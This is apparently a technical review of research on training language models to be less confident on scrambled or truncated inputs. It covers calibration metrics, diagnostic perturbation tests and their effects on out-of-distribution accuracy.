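# Training language models to be less confident on damaged inputs: effects on out-of-distribution accuracy and calibration

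## Confidence, calibration and the penalty on damaged inputs

Language models can give confident answers to text that no longer makes sense. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Out of Order* with a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. The classifier judges whether a passage answers a question. Given "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" and a passage with the dates of Phillips's tenure, it assigned a probability of 1.00 that the passage answered the question. After the words of the question were randomly shuffled to "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?", the probability was still 0.96.

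One proposed remedy is to train the model to be unsure on such text, in the hope that it will rely on better evidence and stay accurate on new kinds of data. In the most direct test, on question answering, *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) found no gain in accuracy on new data and some large losses. Related penalties have improved accuracy in image models, so the outcome seems to depend on what the damage removes and what it leaves.

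### How a model produces a confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own top answer. How that probability arises depends on the kind of model.

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. In natural language inference, for example, the list has three: one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The network computes a raw score for each label, the logit zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

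pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these is the confidence.

An extractive question-answering model selects a span of the passage as its answer. It produces one probability distribution over passage positions for where the answer starts and another for where it ends. Most such models treat the start and end as independent given the question and passage, so a span's probability is the product of its start and end probabilities. The model used in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) returns the span with the highest product. For a question about where the Denver Broncos practised, the start had probability 0.90 and the end 0.89, so the span had probability of about 0.80.

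A model that generates text writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. Long answers therefore get small probabilities even when they are good, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compares this measure with two others. One is the number a model generates when prompted for the probability that its answer is right. The other is the share of sampled answers that agree, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid, in which the model begins to write its confidence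 as "0." and the researchers average the ten digits that could come next, weighting each by its probability.

Models also signal doubt by hedging or by declining to answer (abstention). *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests how models handle unanswerable questions, counts "I don't know" and replies that point out what is wrong with the question as abstention. It does not count direct answers without caveats.

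*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which of the two looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often show signs in those steps of recognising that a question is unanswerable, but then answer it anyway. Anyone who claims to have made a model less confident therefore has to specify which kind of confidence changed. The early experiments on damaged text used the output probabilities of classifiers and extractive models.

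### Entropy and calibration

Confidence looks only at the top answer. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is zero when one answer has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N answers are equally likely. For three labels with probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the terms in the sum are 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, so the entropy is about 0.15 nats, compared with a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10.

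Two distributions can have the same confidence but different entropies. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.04. In practice, entropy tends to rise as confidence falls. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tried both measures on scrambled text and drew the same conclusions from each.

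For an extractive model, the total entropy is the sum of the start and end entropies. Shinoda and colleagues allowed 384 positions, so their maximum was 2 × ln 384, or 11.9 nats. For generated text, nobody can sum over every possible answer, so researchers estimate the entropy from samples. One widely used version, semantic entropy, first groups samples that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as the same answer (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

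Neither quantity measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

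The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into groups Bₘ with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the size of the group:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 20 are right. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so it is overconfident by 0.1 in both, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10.

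ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and a model can bring it to zero without becoming more useful. In the example 68 of the 100 answers are right, so a model that reported 0.68 every time would score a perfect ECE of 0 and would no longer separate its better answers from its worse ones. The Brier score guards against this. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

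Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the overconfident but informative model scores 0.206, which is better than the 0.218 scored by the model that always reports 0.68, even though that model has a perfect ECE. A model that reported 0.8 and 0.5 for the two groups would score 0.196. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities.

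A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 0.5, and the model in the example reaches about 0.67 if ties count as half. Few calibration figures have been published for current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

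The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the distribution. With T = 2, the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 become roughly 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. Researchers choose T to maximise the likelihood of held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that accuracy does not change, because dividing by T keeps the logits in the same order. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that temperature scaling was the simplest of the methods they compared and often the most effective.

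Temperature scaling does little for damaged text. The same T applies to every input and is fitted on held-out data that contain only ordinary examples. Feng and colleagues noted of their own damaged questions that a setting that corrects confidence on average may not correct it on specific inputs. Gupta and colleagues also tried other calibration methods, including label smoothing, which mixes a uniform distribution into the training labels. Smoothing cut ECE on an inference dataset from 0.11 to 0.06, but when they sorted, reversed or shuffled the words, the model still kept its original label about 82% of the time, with or without smoothing. This is indirect evidence, because it measures how often the label stayed the same rather than how confident the model was. Still, it gave researchers a reason to train on the damaged inputs themselves.

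### Where a model should stay right and where it should be unsure

How a model should respond to a changed text depends on what the change did to its meaning. Gupta and colleagues formalize this with an ideal judge f that assigns the right label to every valid input x. A change π destroys meaning if f(π(x)) is undefined because none of the available labels applies. For a meaning-preserving change, such as a paraphrase or a small typing error, f(π(x)) = f(x). Some changes neither destroy nor preserve meaning. For example, Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns to get "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", which is good English with a different meaning, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.99.

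In practice, damage destroys meaning to varying degrees, and a patient reader could probably restore the shuffled Apollo question. Shinoda and colleagues asked people to answer damaged questions and scored their answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. People scored 0.1 when the question was missing, 10.8 when the words were out of order, and 53.2 when only the sentences of the passage were out of order. In the last case, a penalty on confidence trains the model to be less confident on questions that people can often still answer.

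The phrase "out of distribution" (OOD), which refers to data unlike the training data, is also ambiguous. OOD accuracy is accuracy on valid, answerable inputs from a new source. Shinoda and colleagues, for example, trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and measured OOD accuracy on five other question-answering datasets, including one built from news articles. But much of the literature uses "OOD detection" to mean outlier detection, the task of recognising inputs that have no valid answer among those the model can give. A model should behave in nearly opposite ways in the two cases.

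| Input | Example | Right answer exists? | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving change | "How many years did Phillips run the Apollo missions?" | Yes, unchanged | Stay right |
| Meaning-destroying change | "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?" | No, or not reliably | Become unsure or abstain |
| Valid question from a new source (tests OOD accuracy) | A question about a news article, for a model trained on Wikipedia | Yes | Stay right |
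| Input outside the task (tests outlier detection) | A cake recipe in place of the question | No | Become unsure or abstain |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the input, from epistemic uncertainty, which reflects what the model has not learned. If a shuffle has removed the answer from a question, further training cannot recover it, but more data would help with a valid question from an unfamiliar source. Training on damaged inputs directly teaches the model to express aleatoric uncertainty, and its advocates expected it to affect the other rows of the table as well.

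### The penalty and its variants

In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) added an entropy term that rewards spread-out predictions on ordinary training inputs, to discourage overfitting. Feng and colleagues later applied the term to damaged inputs, which they made by deleting words from questions one by one for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. From here on, "confidence penalty" means this later version.

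Write x for a clean input with right answer y, and x̃ for the same input after a meaning-destroying perturbation. Training then minimises

loss = −ln p(y | x) − λ H(p(· | x̃))

averaged over the training set. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer on clean text. The second falls as the model's predictions on damaged text spread out. (Gupta and colleagues print a plus sign before the entropy term. Read literally with a positive λ, that would reward confidence, but their description and results show that they meant the opposite.)

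The coefficient λ sets how much weight the entropy on damaged inputs has relative to the cross-entropy on clean text, and setting it to zero removes the penalty. Suppose the model predicts 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 on a damaged input, and that moving to equal thirds would raise the entropy by 0.94 nats. Suppose this change also lowers the probability of the right label on clean text from 0.97 to 0.90, which adds 0.075 to the cross-entropy. With λ = 0.1, the higher entropy subtracts 0.094 from the loss, so the total loss falls and training encourages the change. With λ = 0.01, it subtracts only 0.009, so the total loss rises and training discourages the change. A network that learns to tell damaged text from clean text can avoid this trade-off, because it can be unsure on damaged text while staying confident on clean text.

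Published values of λ vary widely. Shinoda and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1.0 and 5.0 for each perturbation and kept the value with the best accuracy on SQuAD. Feng and colleagues used 0.001 for text and 0.0001 for questions about images. These values are not directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues alternated between the two terms and gave each its own copy of the optimisation method Adam. Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, so with separate copies, multiplying one term by a constant has little effect.

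Researchers have not agreed on how a model should respond to nonsense. For Pham and colleagues, an ideal system picks a "reject" option if the task has one and performs at chance if it does not. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) imagined one system that calls every scrambled pair of sentences "neutral" and another that gives all three labels equal probability. They trained for the second because they thought an ideal model would be "ambivalent" about scrambled sentences. The main variants of the penalty reflect these choices.

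**Uniform target labels.** This method replaces the entropy term with ordinary cross-entropy, using a target of 1/N for every label on each damaged input. The best possible prediction is the same as under the entropy penalty, but the gradients differ. For the prediction 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the uniform target pushes down the top logit about five times as hard as the entropy term does at λ = 1. The entropy term's gradient shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches one, so the term is weak where the model is most certain.

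Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label for damaged inputs and trained on all the labels together. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) did the same in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, with one scrambled example for every intact one. They shuffled single words, pairs and triples in equal shares. A model trained this way becomes confident that a damaged input is invalid, rather than becoming unsure, which is a form of abstention.

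**A confidence threshold** rejects any input on which the model's top probability falls below a cut-off, without changing the model. Gupta and colleagues searched for the best cut-off between 1/N and 1 on separate data that included damaged examples. The method works only if the model is already less confident on damaged text than on clean text, so they also tried it on models trained with the entropy penalty.

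### The hope behind the penalty

The case for expecting more than good manners on nonsense starts from a way of measuring what a model uses. Let ŷ be the model's answer to the clean input. Shinoda and colleagues consider the difference

d = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x̃)

and read it as the extent to which the model relied on whatever the perturbation took away. For the Apollo question d is 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04, which suggests that word order contributed almost nothing. The penalty keeps the first probability high and drives the second down. With two labels and complete success on the damaged question, the second would fall to 0.5 and d would rise to about 0.5. On this reading, a model that becomes unsure when word order disappears must have been using word order.

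Shinoda and colleagues paired each of their four perturbations with a feature that people need for reading. Deleting words such as "the" and "of" removes function words, deleting the question removes question words, shuffling words removes syntax, and shuffling sentences removes the relations between sentences. By the same reasoning, a model that loses confidence under all four perturbations should be using all four features.

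Some researchers used the penalty without claiming that it would improve accuracy on new data. Feng and colleagues wanted models whose important words would make sense to a human reader, and Gupta and colleagues wanted models that recognise invalid input. Al-Negheimish and colleagues came closer to claiming better accuracy, because they aimed to preserve the importance of word order and expected less reliance on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

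Question-answering models do poorly on new domains and on passages with misleading sentences added, while people do well on both. The same models can also answer damaged questions that people can't. Shinoda and colleagues suspected that both behaviors come from the models' reliance on spurious features. If the penalty made the models rely on the evidence people use, their accuracy on new data should improve, and the researchers tested whether it did.

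## Tests of how models respond to text that has lost its meaning

Diagnostic tests led researchers to suspect that models rely on spurious features. They damaged the inputs to a trained model and recorded whether its answers changed. If an answer stays the same, the remaining text must contain enough to produce it. A feature that remains after the damage and still helps predict the original label is called a surviving feature.

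### Deleting words until the answer changes

Feng and colleagues called their method of deleting words one at a time "input reduction". At each step, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's confidence in its answer would drop without each remaining word, then deleted the word with the smallest estimated drop. They used beam search, which follows several orders of deletion in parallel, to help find the shortest version.

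Often only one or two words remained. The average was 2.27 words for SQuAD questions, 2.30 for questions about images, and 1.50 for hypotheses, the second sentence of each pair in the natural language inference dataset SNLI. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. But the model still had the full passage, which was only two sentences long and contained few other plausible answers.

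Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. Human F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the reduced one, and accuracy on the image questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% where the premise entailed the hypothesis, but only from 76.2% to 60.6% where the premise contradicted it. The reduced contradiction examples may still have contained some hints to the label, or people may be unwilling to call an isolated word an entailment.

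The model kept its right answer on every reduced example, but only because input reduction stops before the answer changes. The method searches for the inputs on which a model behaves worst, so it can show that such inputs exist but not how often ordinary damage would leave an answer unchanged.

### Fixed transformations and random shuffles

Gupta and colleagues tested how RoBERTa-base responds to damaged text by applying nine fixed transformations to several datasets. In the inference dataset MNLI, they damaged only the hypothesis. Crowd workers also judged whether samples of the damaged sentences were meaningless.

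| Transformation | What it does | Same label on MNLI (%) | Judged meaningless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order | 79.1 | 94.1 |
| Reverse | Reverses the word order | 76.9 | 95.6 |
| Shuffle | Shuffles until no two neighbours remain together | 79.4 | 94.2 |
| CopySort | Replaces the hypothesis with the sorted premise | 90.5* | 95.4 |
| Drop | Deletes the less important half of the words | 69.4 | 85.8 |
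| Repeat | Overwrites that half with important words | 49.7 | 100 |
| Replace | Overwrites that half with random words | 63.0 | 91.2 |
| CopyOne | Reduces the hypothesis to one important word from the premise | 80.4* | 100 |
| PBSMT | Generates a hypothesis with a crude translation system trained on one label | 57.0 | 79.9 |

*Share labelled "entailment", because the original hypothesis is gone.

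When the words of the hypothesis were sorted alphabetically, the model kept its prediction in 79% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected by chance, and its average confidence was about 95%. In one example, "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and the probability of entailment fell from 0.99 to 0.97. Reordering the words changed fewer predictions than deleting or overwriting half of them. Neither a larger model nor a different architecture solved the problem. Agreement with the original predictions averaged 71.7% for RoBERTa-base and 73.5% for RoBERTa-large, and 73.5% and 75.8% for two recurrent networks, which read words in sequence.

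A single shuffle might happen to leave a helpful phrase in place. Sinha and colleagues therefore shuffled both sentences of each pair 100 times, so that no word kept its original position. Their measure, permutation acceptance, starts from aᵢ, the share of example i's shuffled versions to which the model gives the correct label. It then counts the examples for which that share exceeds a threshold x:

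Ωₓ = (number of examples with aᵢ > x) / N

Ω_max is the share of examples for which at least one of the 100 shuffles gets the correct label, and Ω_rand is the share for which more than a third do. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large had an ordinary accuracy of 90.6%, an Ω_max of 98.7% and an Ω_rand of 79.4%.

The 98.7% figure is the less informative of the two, although it became the headline. A program that guessed at random on every shuffle would almost certainly get at least one of 100 right, with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰. The same program would score just under 50% on Ω_rand, so 79.4% is well above chance. The clearest figure is the average share of shuffled versions labelled correctly, which was 70.7% for pairs that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly when intact. Its probabilities on the accepted shuffles were heavily concentrated on one label, so these were not just lucky guesses.

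Sinha and colleagues also examined which shuffled sentences the models still labelled correctly. The models did better on shuffles that kept more neighbouring words together, but even on those that kept the fewest, they gave the correct label about 66% of the time. The transformer models were also more likely to label a shuffle correctly when its words stood near their usual kinds of neighbour, such as a noun near an adjective. This suggests that even these small models partly reconstruct the sentence.

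### What people can do with the same text

These results would mean little if people could read the damaged text equally well. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to try to reconstruct 450 damaged inference examples and then label them. The workers labelled 35% correctly, compared with 77% of intact examples. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts in language inference 200 shuffled pairs, chosen because RoBERTa-large had labelled them all correctly. The experts scored 58% and 38%. Because of how the pairs were chosen, these scores are better compared with chance than with the model's.

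Shinoda and colleagues make the most direct comparison for question answering. The models in this table had ordinary training, with no penalty on damaged inputs. All scores are F1.

| Damage to SQuAD input | People | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Function words deleted | 28.1 | 54.2 | 61.0 |
| Question deleted | 0.1 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 10.8 | 26.5 | 29.3 |
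| Sentences shuffled | 53.2 | 83.9 | 87.3 |

Both models beat people under all four kinds of damage, but part of the gap comes from the set-up. Annotators could leave the answer blank if nothing seemed plausible, while the models always had to choose a span. The human score of 0.1 when the question was removed probably reflects people declining to guess. The shuffling also kept the words of the correct answer together, so "Denver Broncos" stayed intact. The human score on undamaged text came from the public SQuAD leaderboard rather than from the same annotators, which makes the drop to 53.2 for shuffled sentences hard to interpret. Many SQuAD questions can be answered from a single sentence of the passage, so careful readers might have done better.

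The models' confidence, measured by entropy, varied across the four kinds of damage. They were already fairly unsure when the question was removed, which people found impossible to answer. BERT's entropy was 7.0 nats and RoBERTa's 8.3, out of a maximum of 11.9. An entropy of 7.0 is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about 33 positions each for the start and end of the answer. The models were most confident when the sentences were shuffled, a change that often still let people answer. BERT's entropy on shuffled sentences was 1.43, almost the same as the 1.38 on clean text.

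### Training on shuffled text alone

Gupta and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and testing it on normal ones. Accuracy fell from 87.3% with normal training to 84.6% with shuffled training on MNLI, from 94.0% to 92.0% on film reviews, and from 89.5% to 84.8% on a small paraphrase dataset.

In this test the model can't learn the task from word order, because the training examples don't preserve it. It must learn from the features that survive, and its score on normal text measures how much of the task it can learn from them. On MNLI, it scored 2.7 points below the normal accuracy. But RoBERTa had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so it may have restored some of the word order by itself.

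The reverse test shows that surviving features are enough for high accuracy on the benchmark, but not that a normally trained model depends on them. The evidence for that dependence is the earlier finding that such a model gives the same answers when only those features are left.

### Why a surviving feature need not be a shortcut

Together, the two kinds of test are strong evidence that useful information survives the damage and that models can use it. The argument by Shinoda and colleagues also requires that the surviving features cause low accuracy on new data.

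The diagnostic tests show that features that survive the damage help predict the label in the training data, and that the model has learned to use them. Relying on these features causes errors on new data only if their relationship to the label is different there. The tests can't show whether it is, because they use only damaged examples from the original dataset.

Two of Gupta and colleagues' examples suggest that a model's confidence on scrambled text can come from either reliable or unreliable features. One film review calls its subject "a by-the-numbers effort", and the model still rated it negative with a probability above 0.99 after the words were sorted. "By-the-numbers" is a criticism in almost any film review, so a model that relies on such words should also do well on reviews from another website. The CopySort test points to a less reliable feature, word overlap. The model labelled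 a hypothesis made of the premise's own words "entailment" 90.5% of the time, which suggests that it treats shared words as evidence of entailment. That works on many ordinary pairs but fails on "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". Penalizing confidence on scrambled text discourages the model from relying on either kind of feature.

A stable answer also does not prove that the model ignored what the damage removed. Suppose a sentence has two clues, its word order and its vocabulary, and either is enough for 95% confidence. Shuffling the words removes the first clue but barely changes the confidence, even if the model used both clues on the intact sentence. The difference d that Shinoda and colleagues used to measure reliance would then be close to zero.

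Sinha and colleagues also tested an MNLI-trained RoBERTa-large on ANLI, a harder inference dataset from outside the training distribution. When the model had labeled the intact pair correctly, only 39.2% of shuffles kept the correct label in the first part of ANLI, compared with 70.7% on MNLI. This fits the idea that the features that survive shuffling are less useful on unfamiliar data. But the model labeled only 45.6% of the intact pairs in that part correctly, so many of its right answers may have been lucky guesses, which would not survive shuffling either.

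### Large language models and scrambled text

Those tests used models that are small by current standards. A much larger model may be able to work out what the damaged text originally said, in which case a confident answer could be justified.

GPT-4 could already make sense of heavily scrambled words. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news sentences, so that "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het". When GPT-4 reconstructed the sentences, it removed about 95% of the difference between the scrambled and original text. The paper also tested how well models answered questions about the sentences, using their accuracy when random letters replaced the real ones as a baseline. With scrambled sentences, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the accuracy that intact sentences added over that baseline. The other models did much worse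 at this level of scrambling.

Recognizing words whose inner letters have been scrambled is easier than it looks. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) argues that few English words become identical when scrambled this way, and that context usually separates the few that do, such as "form" and "from". *Word Form Matters* (2025) traced how language models recover scrambled words by comparing their internal representations of scrambled and intact words. The two grew more similar from layer to layer, though less so as the scrambling increased.

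*Reasoning or a Semblance of it* (2024) reports that shuffling every word in the facts needed for a question had little effect on large language models. It raises the possibility that the models restore the order internally, but they could also succeed by matching words between the question and the facts. To separate these explanations, a test needs questions that can't be answered without knowing the word order.

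Even simple arithmetic problems can depend on word order. In "7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms", a reader needs the order to know which number belongs to which animal. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shuffled the words in such problems and inserted exclamation marks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. It fell less, from 98% to 61%, on questions about short texts describing invented people and things, where finding the right keyword is often enough. The exclamation marks make this test harsher than shuffling alone, but the larger drop on arithmetic suggests that GPT-4o had not fully restored the order.

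Starting from the shuffled text, Duan and colleagues searched for strings that look like noise to people but that language models can translate back into the original. Given these strings, GPT-4o scored 88% on the invented texts and 53% on the arithmetic. People's ability to read a text is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can read it.

More recently, in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the words in three models' own reasoning, left the question intact, and had the models answer straight after reading both. On competition mathematics, OLMo-3.1-32B went from 78.0% to 77.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 88.7% to 89.7%, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 91.3% to 62.2%. Replacing the reasoning with random words left no model above 3.3%, and masking every digit in the mathematical reasoning reduced accuracy to zero. On programming problems, shuffling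 cut OLMo from 55.9% to 0.3% and DeepSeek from 63.5% to 27.2%. Mathematical reasoning usually contains the final answer, which a model can find even when the words are shuffled, but a program depends on the order of its parts.

A model that recovers the meaning of damaged text may still not notice the damage. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) tested whether models can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. Models averaged 71.6% accuracy when the two sentences contained the same words in a different order, and 87.9% for other errors. People scored 83.1% and 89.7%, respectively.

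### Questions with a part missing

Deleting part of an input can remove information that unscrambling can't restore, though the rest of the input sometimes reveals what is missing. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Differences in style may have revealed the right answers.

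To check whether the models had memorised the tests, the researchers removed the information from the options instead, for example by making all four identical. The models then did little or no better than the baseline. In a second test, the models judged each option separately. In several cases they scored lower than when they saw the options together, so they had probably been comparing them. In a third test, LLaMA-2 first guessed the missing question and then answered it. Among 43 science questions where the guessed question was answerable and led to the right answer, 42% of the guesses meant the same as the original.

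Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, from the options alone. Letting the models reason first improved their scores in only 15 of 36 cases. The researchers also read the reasoning of three models. When a model guessed the missing question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

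Other successes came from shortcuts. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong. The accuracy score alone can't distinguish a shortcut like this from a correct guess at what the question asked. The model's written reasoning helps, although it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

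The clearest cases are inputs whose missing information nobody can recover. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and had people discard any that were still solvable. They counted a response as correct if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the number. GPT-4o did so in 46.9% of cases, OpenAI's o1 in 55.7% and DeepSeek-R1 in only 16.5%, although DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens per response to these problems, compared with 1,226 for the complete ones.

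The models did far better when the damage was obvious. Fan and colleagues also paired the text of one problem with the question from another. For example, a story about cookies ended with a question about how many pencils someone had. GPT-4o rejected 96.3% of these problems, o1 rejected 99.0% and DeepSeek-R1 rejected 84.3%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The researchers counted refusals and did not measure confidence, and a model that supplies a number may still assign it a low probability.

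## Training experiments on text: the penalty and accuracy on new data

In the first experiments that trained text models with the confidence penalty, the models learned to give low-confidence predictions on the kinds of damaged text they were trained on. Their accuracy on ordinary text from the same datasets rarely changed by more than about a percentage point. Few of these experiments measured accuracy on data from a new source.

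### Low costs on familiar data

Feng and colleagues started with models already trained on their tasks. They ran input reduction on every training example, then continued training with two batches of normal examples followed by two batches of shortened ones. The SQuAD score went from 77.41 to 78.03, accuracy on SNLI from 85.71% to 85.72%, and accuracy on the image questions from 61.61% to 61.54%.

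They then ran input reduction again on the new models, and it stopped earlier, leaving an average of 4.97 words per SQuAD question instead of 2.27. The question about Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. People who saw the new reduced questions scored 51.6 F1, up from 31.7 with the old ones but still well below the 80.6 for full questions.

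The choice of damaged examples mattered. When Feng and colleagues instead deleted words at random, down to the same lengths, training neither improved accuracy nor made input reduction stop earlier. Perhaps the models were already unsure on most random fragments, so the penalty would have changed little.

Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with one shuffled version of each example. Accuracy on intact pairs rose slightly, from 90.5% to 90.8%. The share of examples that the model labeled correctly in at least one of 100 shuffled versions fell from 98.4% to 32.8%.

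The second figure, about 33%, is what a model scores if it gives every shuffled pair the same label, because about a third of the examples have that label. Random guessing scores close to 100% on this measure, so the model had not started to guess. The scores on the other test sets all fell between 32.8% and 33.4%, which fits this reading. The penalty had apparently made the labels almost equally probable, with the same one always slightly ahead. Sinha and colleagues noted that no score came close to zero and saw room for better methods, but a model could score zero only by identifying the right label every time and avoiding it.

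Gupta and colleagues trained an already trained RoBERTa-base for three more epochs with the penalty. The share of damaged examples that kept their original label fell to an average of 35%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance with three labels. They also compared three ways of rejecting damaged inputs. Each cell below gives the accuracy on valid examples, then the share of damaged examples rejected, both in percent.

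| Dataset | Accuracy with normal training | Confidence threshold only | Penalty plus threshold | Extra "invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 87.3 | 83.4 / 58.0 | 86.1 / 89.2 | 85.4 / 97.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 90.9* | 88.0 / 54.7 | 89.7 / 93.5 | 90.9 / 98.4 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 90.7* | 90.3 / 29.2 | 90.3 / 88.7 | 90.1 / 95.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 89.5 | 89.5 / 36.8 | 88.2 / 99.4 | 88.7 / 99.8 |
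| SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.0 | 90.4 / 35.8 | 92.7 / 95.4 | 92.8 / 96.4 |

*Elsewhere the paper gives 90.7 for SNLI and 94.0 for QQP.

A threshold alone worked badly. It doesn't change the model, so the drop in accuracy from 87.3% to 83.4% on MNLI must come from valid examples that fell below the cut-off. The penalty method also uses a cut-off, which may explain some of its accuracy loss. That loss exceeds one point on MNLI, MRPC and SST-2, although on MRPC, which has only 408 validation pairs, it amounts to five pairs. The extra label caught more damaged examples than the penalty on every dataset, with a similar loss of accuracy.

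Al-Negheimish and colleagues also had good results with an "invalid" label. Their BERT model, trained on MNLI, rejected between 94.5% and 99.5% of shuffled pairs, depending on which sentence they shuffled and how finely. It rejected only 1.4% of intact pairs.

### Early evidence on new data

Feng et al. and Gupta et al. tested their models only on held-out examples from the training datasets. Sinha et al. trained their models on MNLI and also tested them on other inference datasets.

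| Test set | Normal training (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as training | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| MNLI, other genres | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| SNLI | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| ANLI, part 1 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| ANLI, part 2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| ANLI, part 3 | 26.8 | 24.3 |

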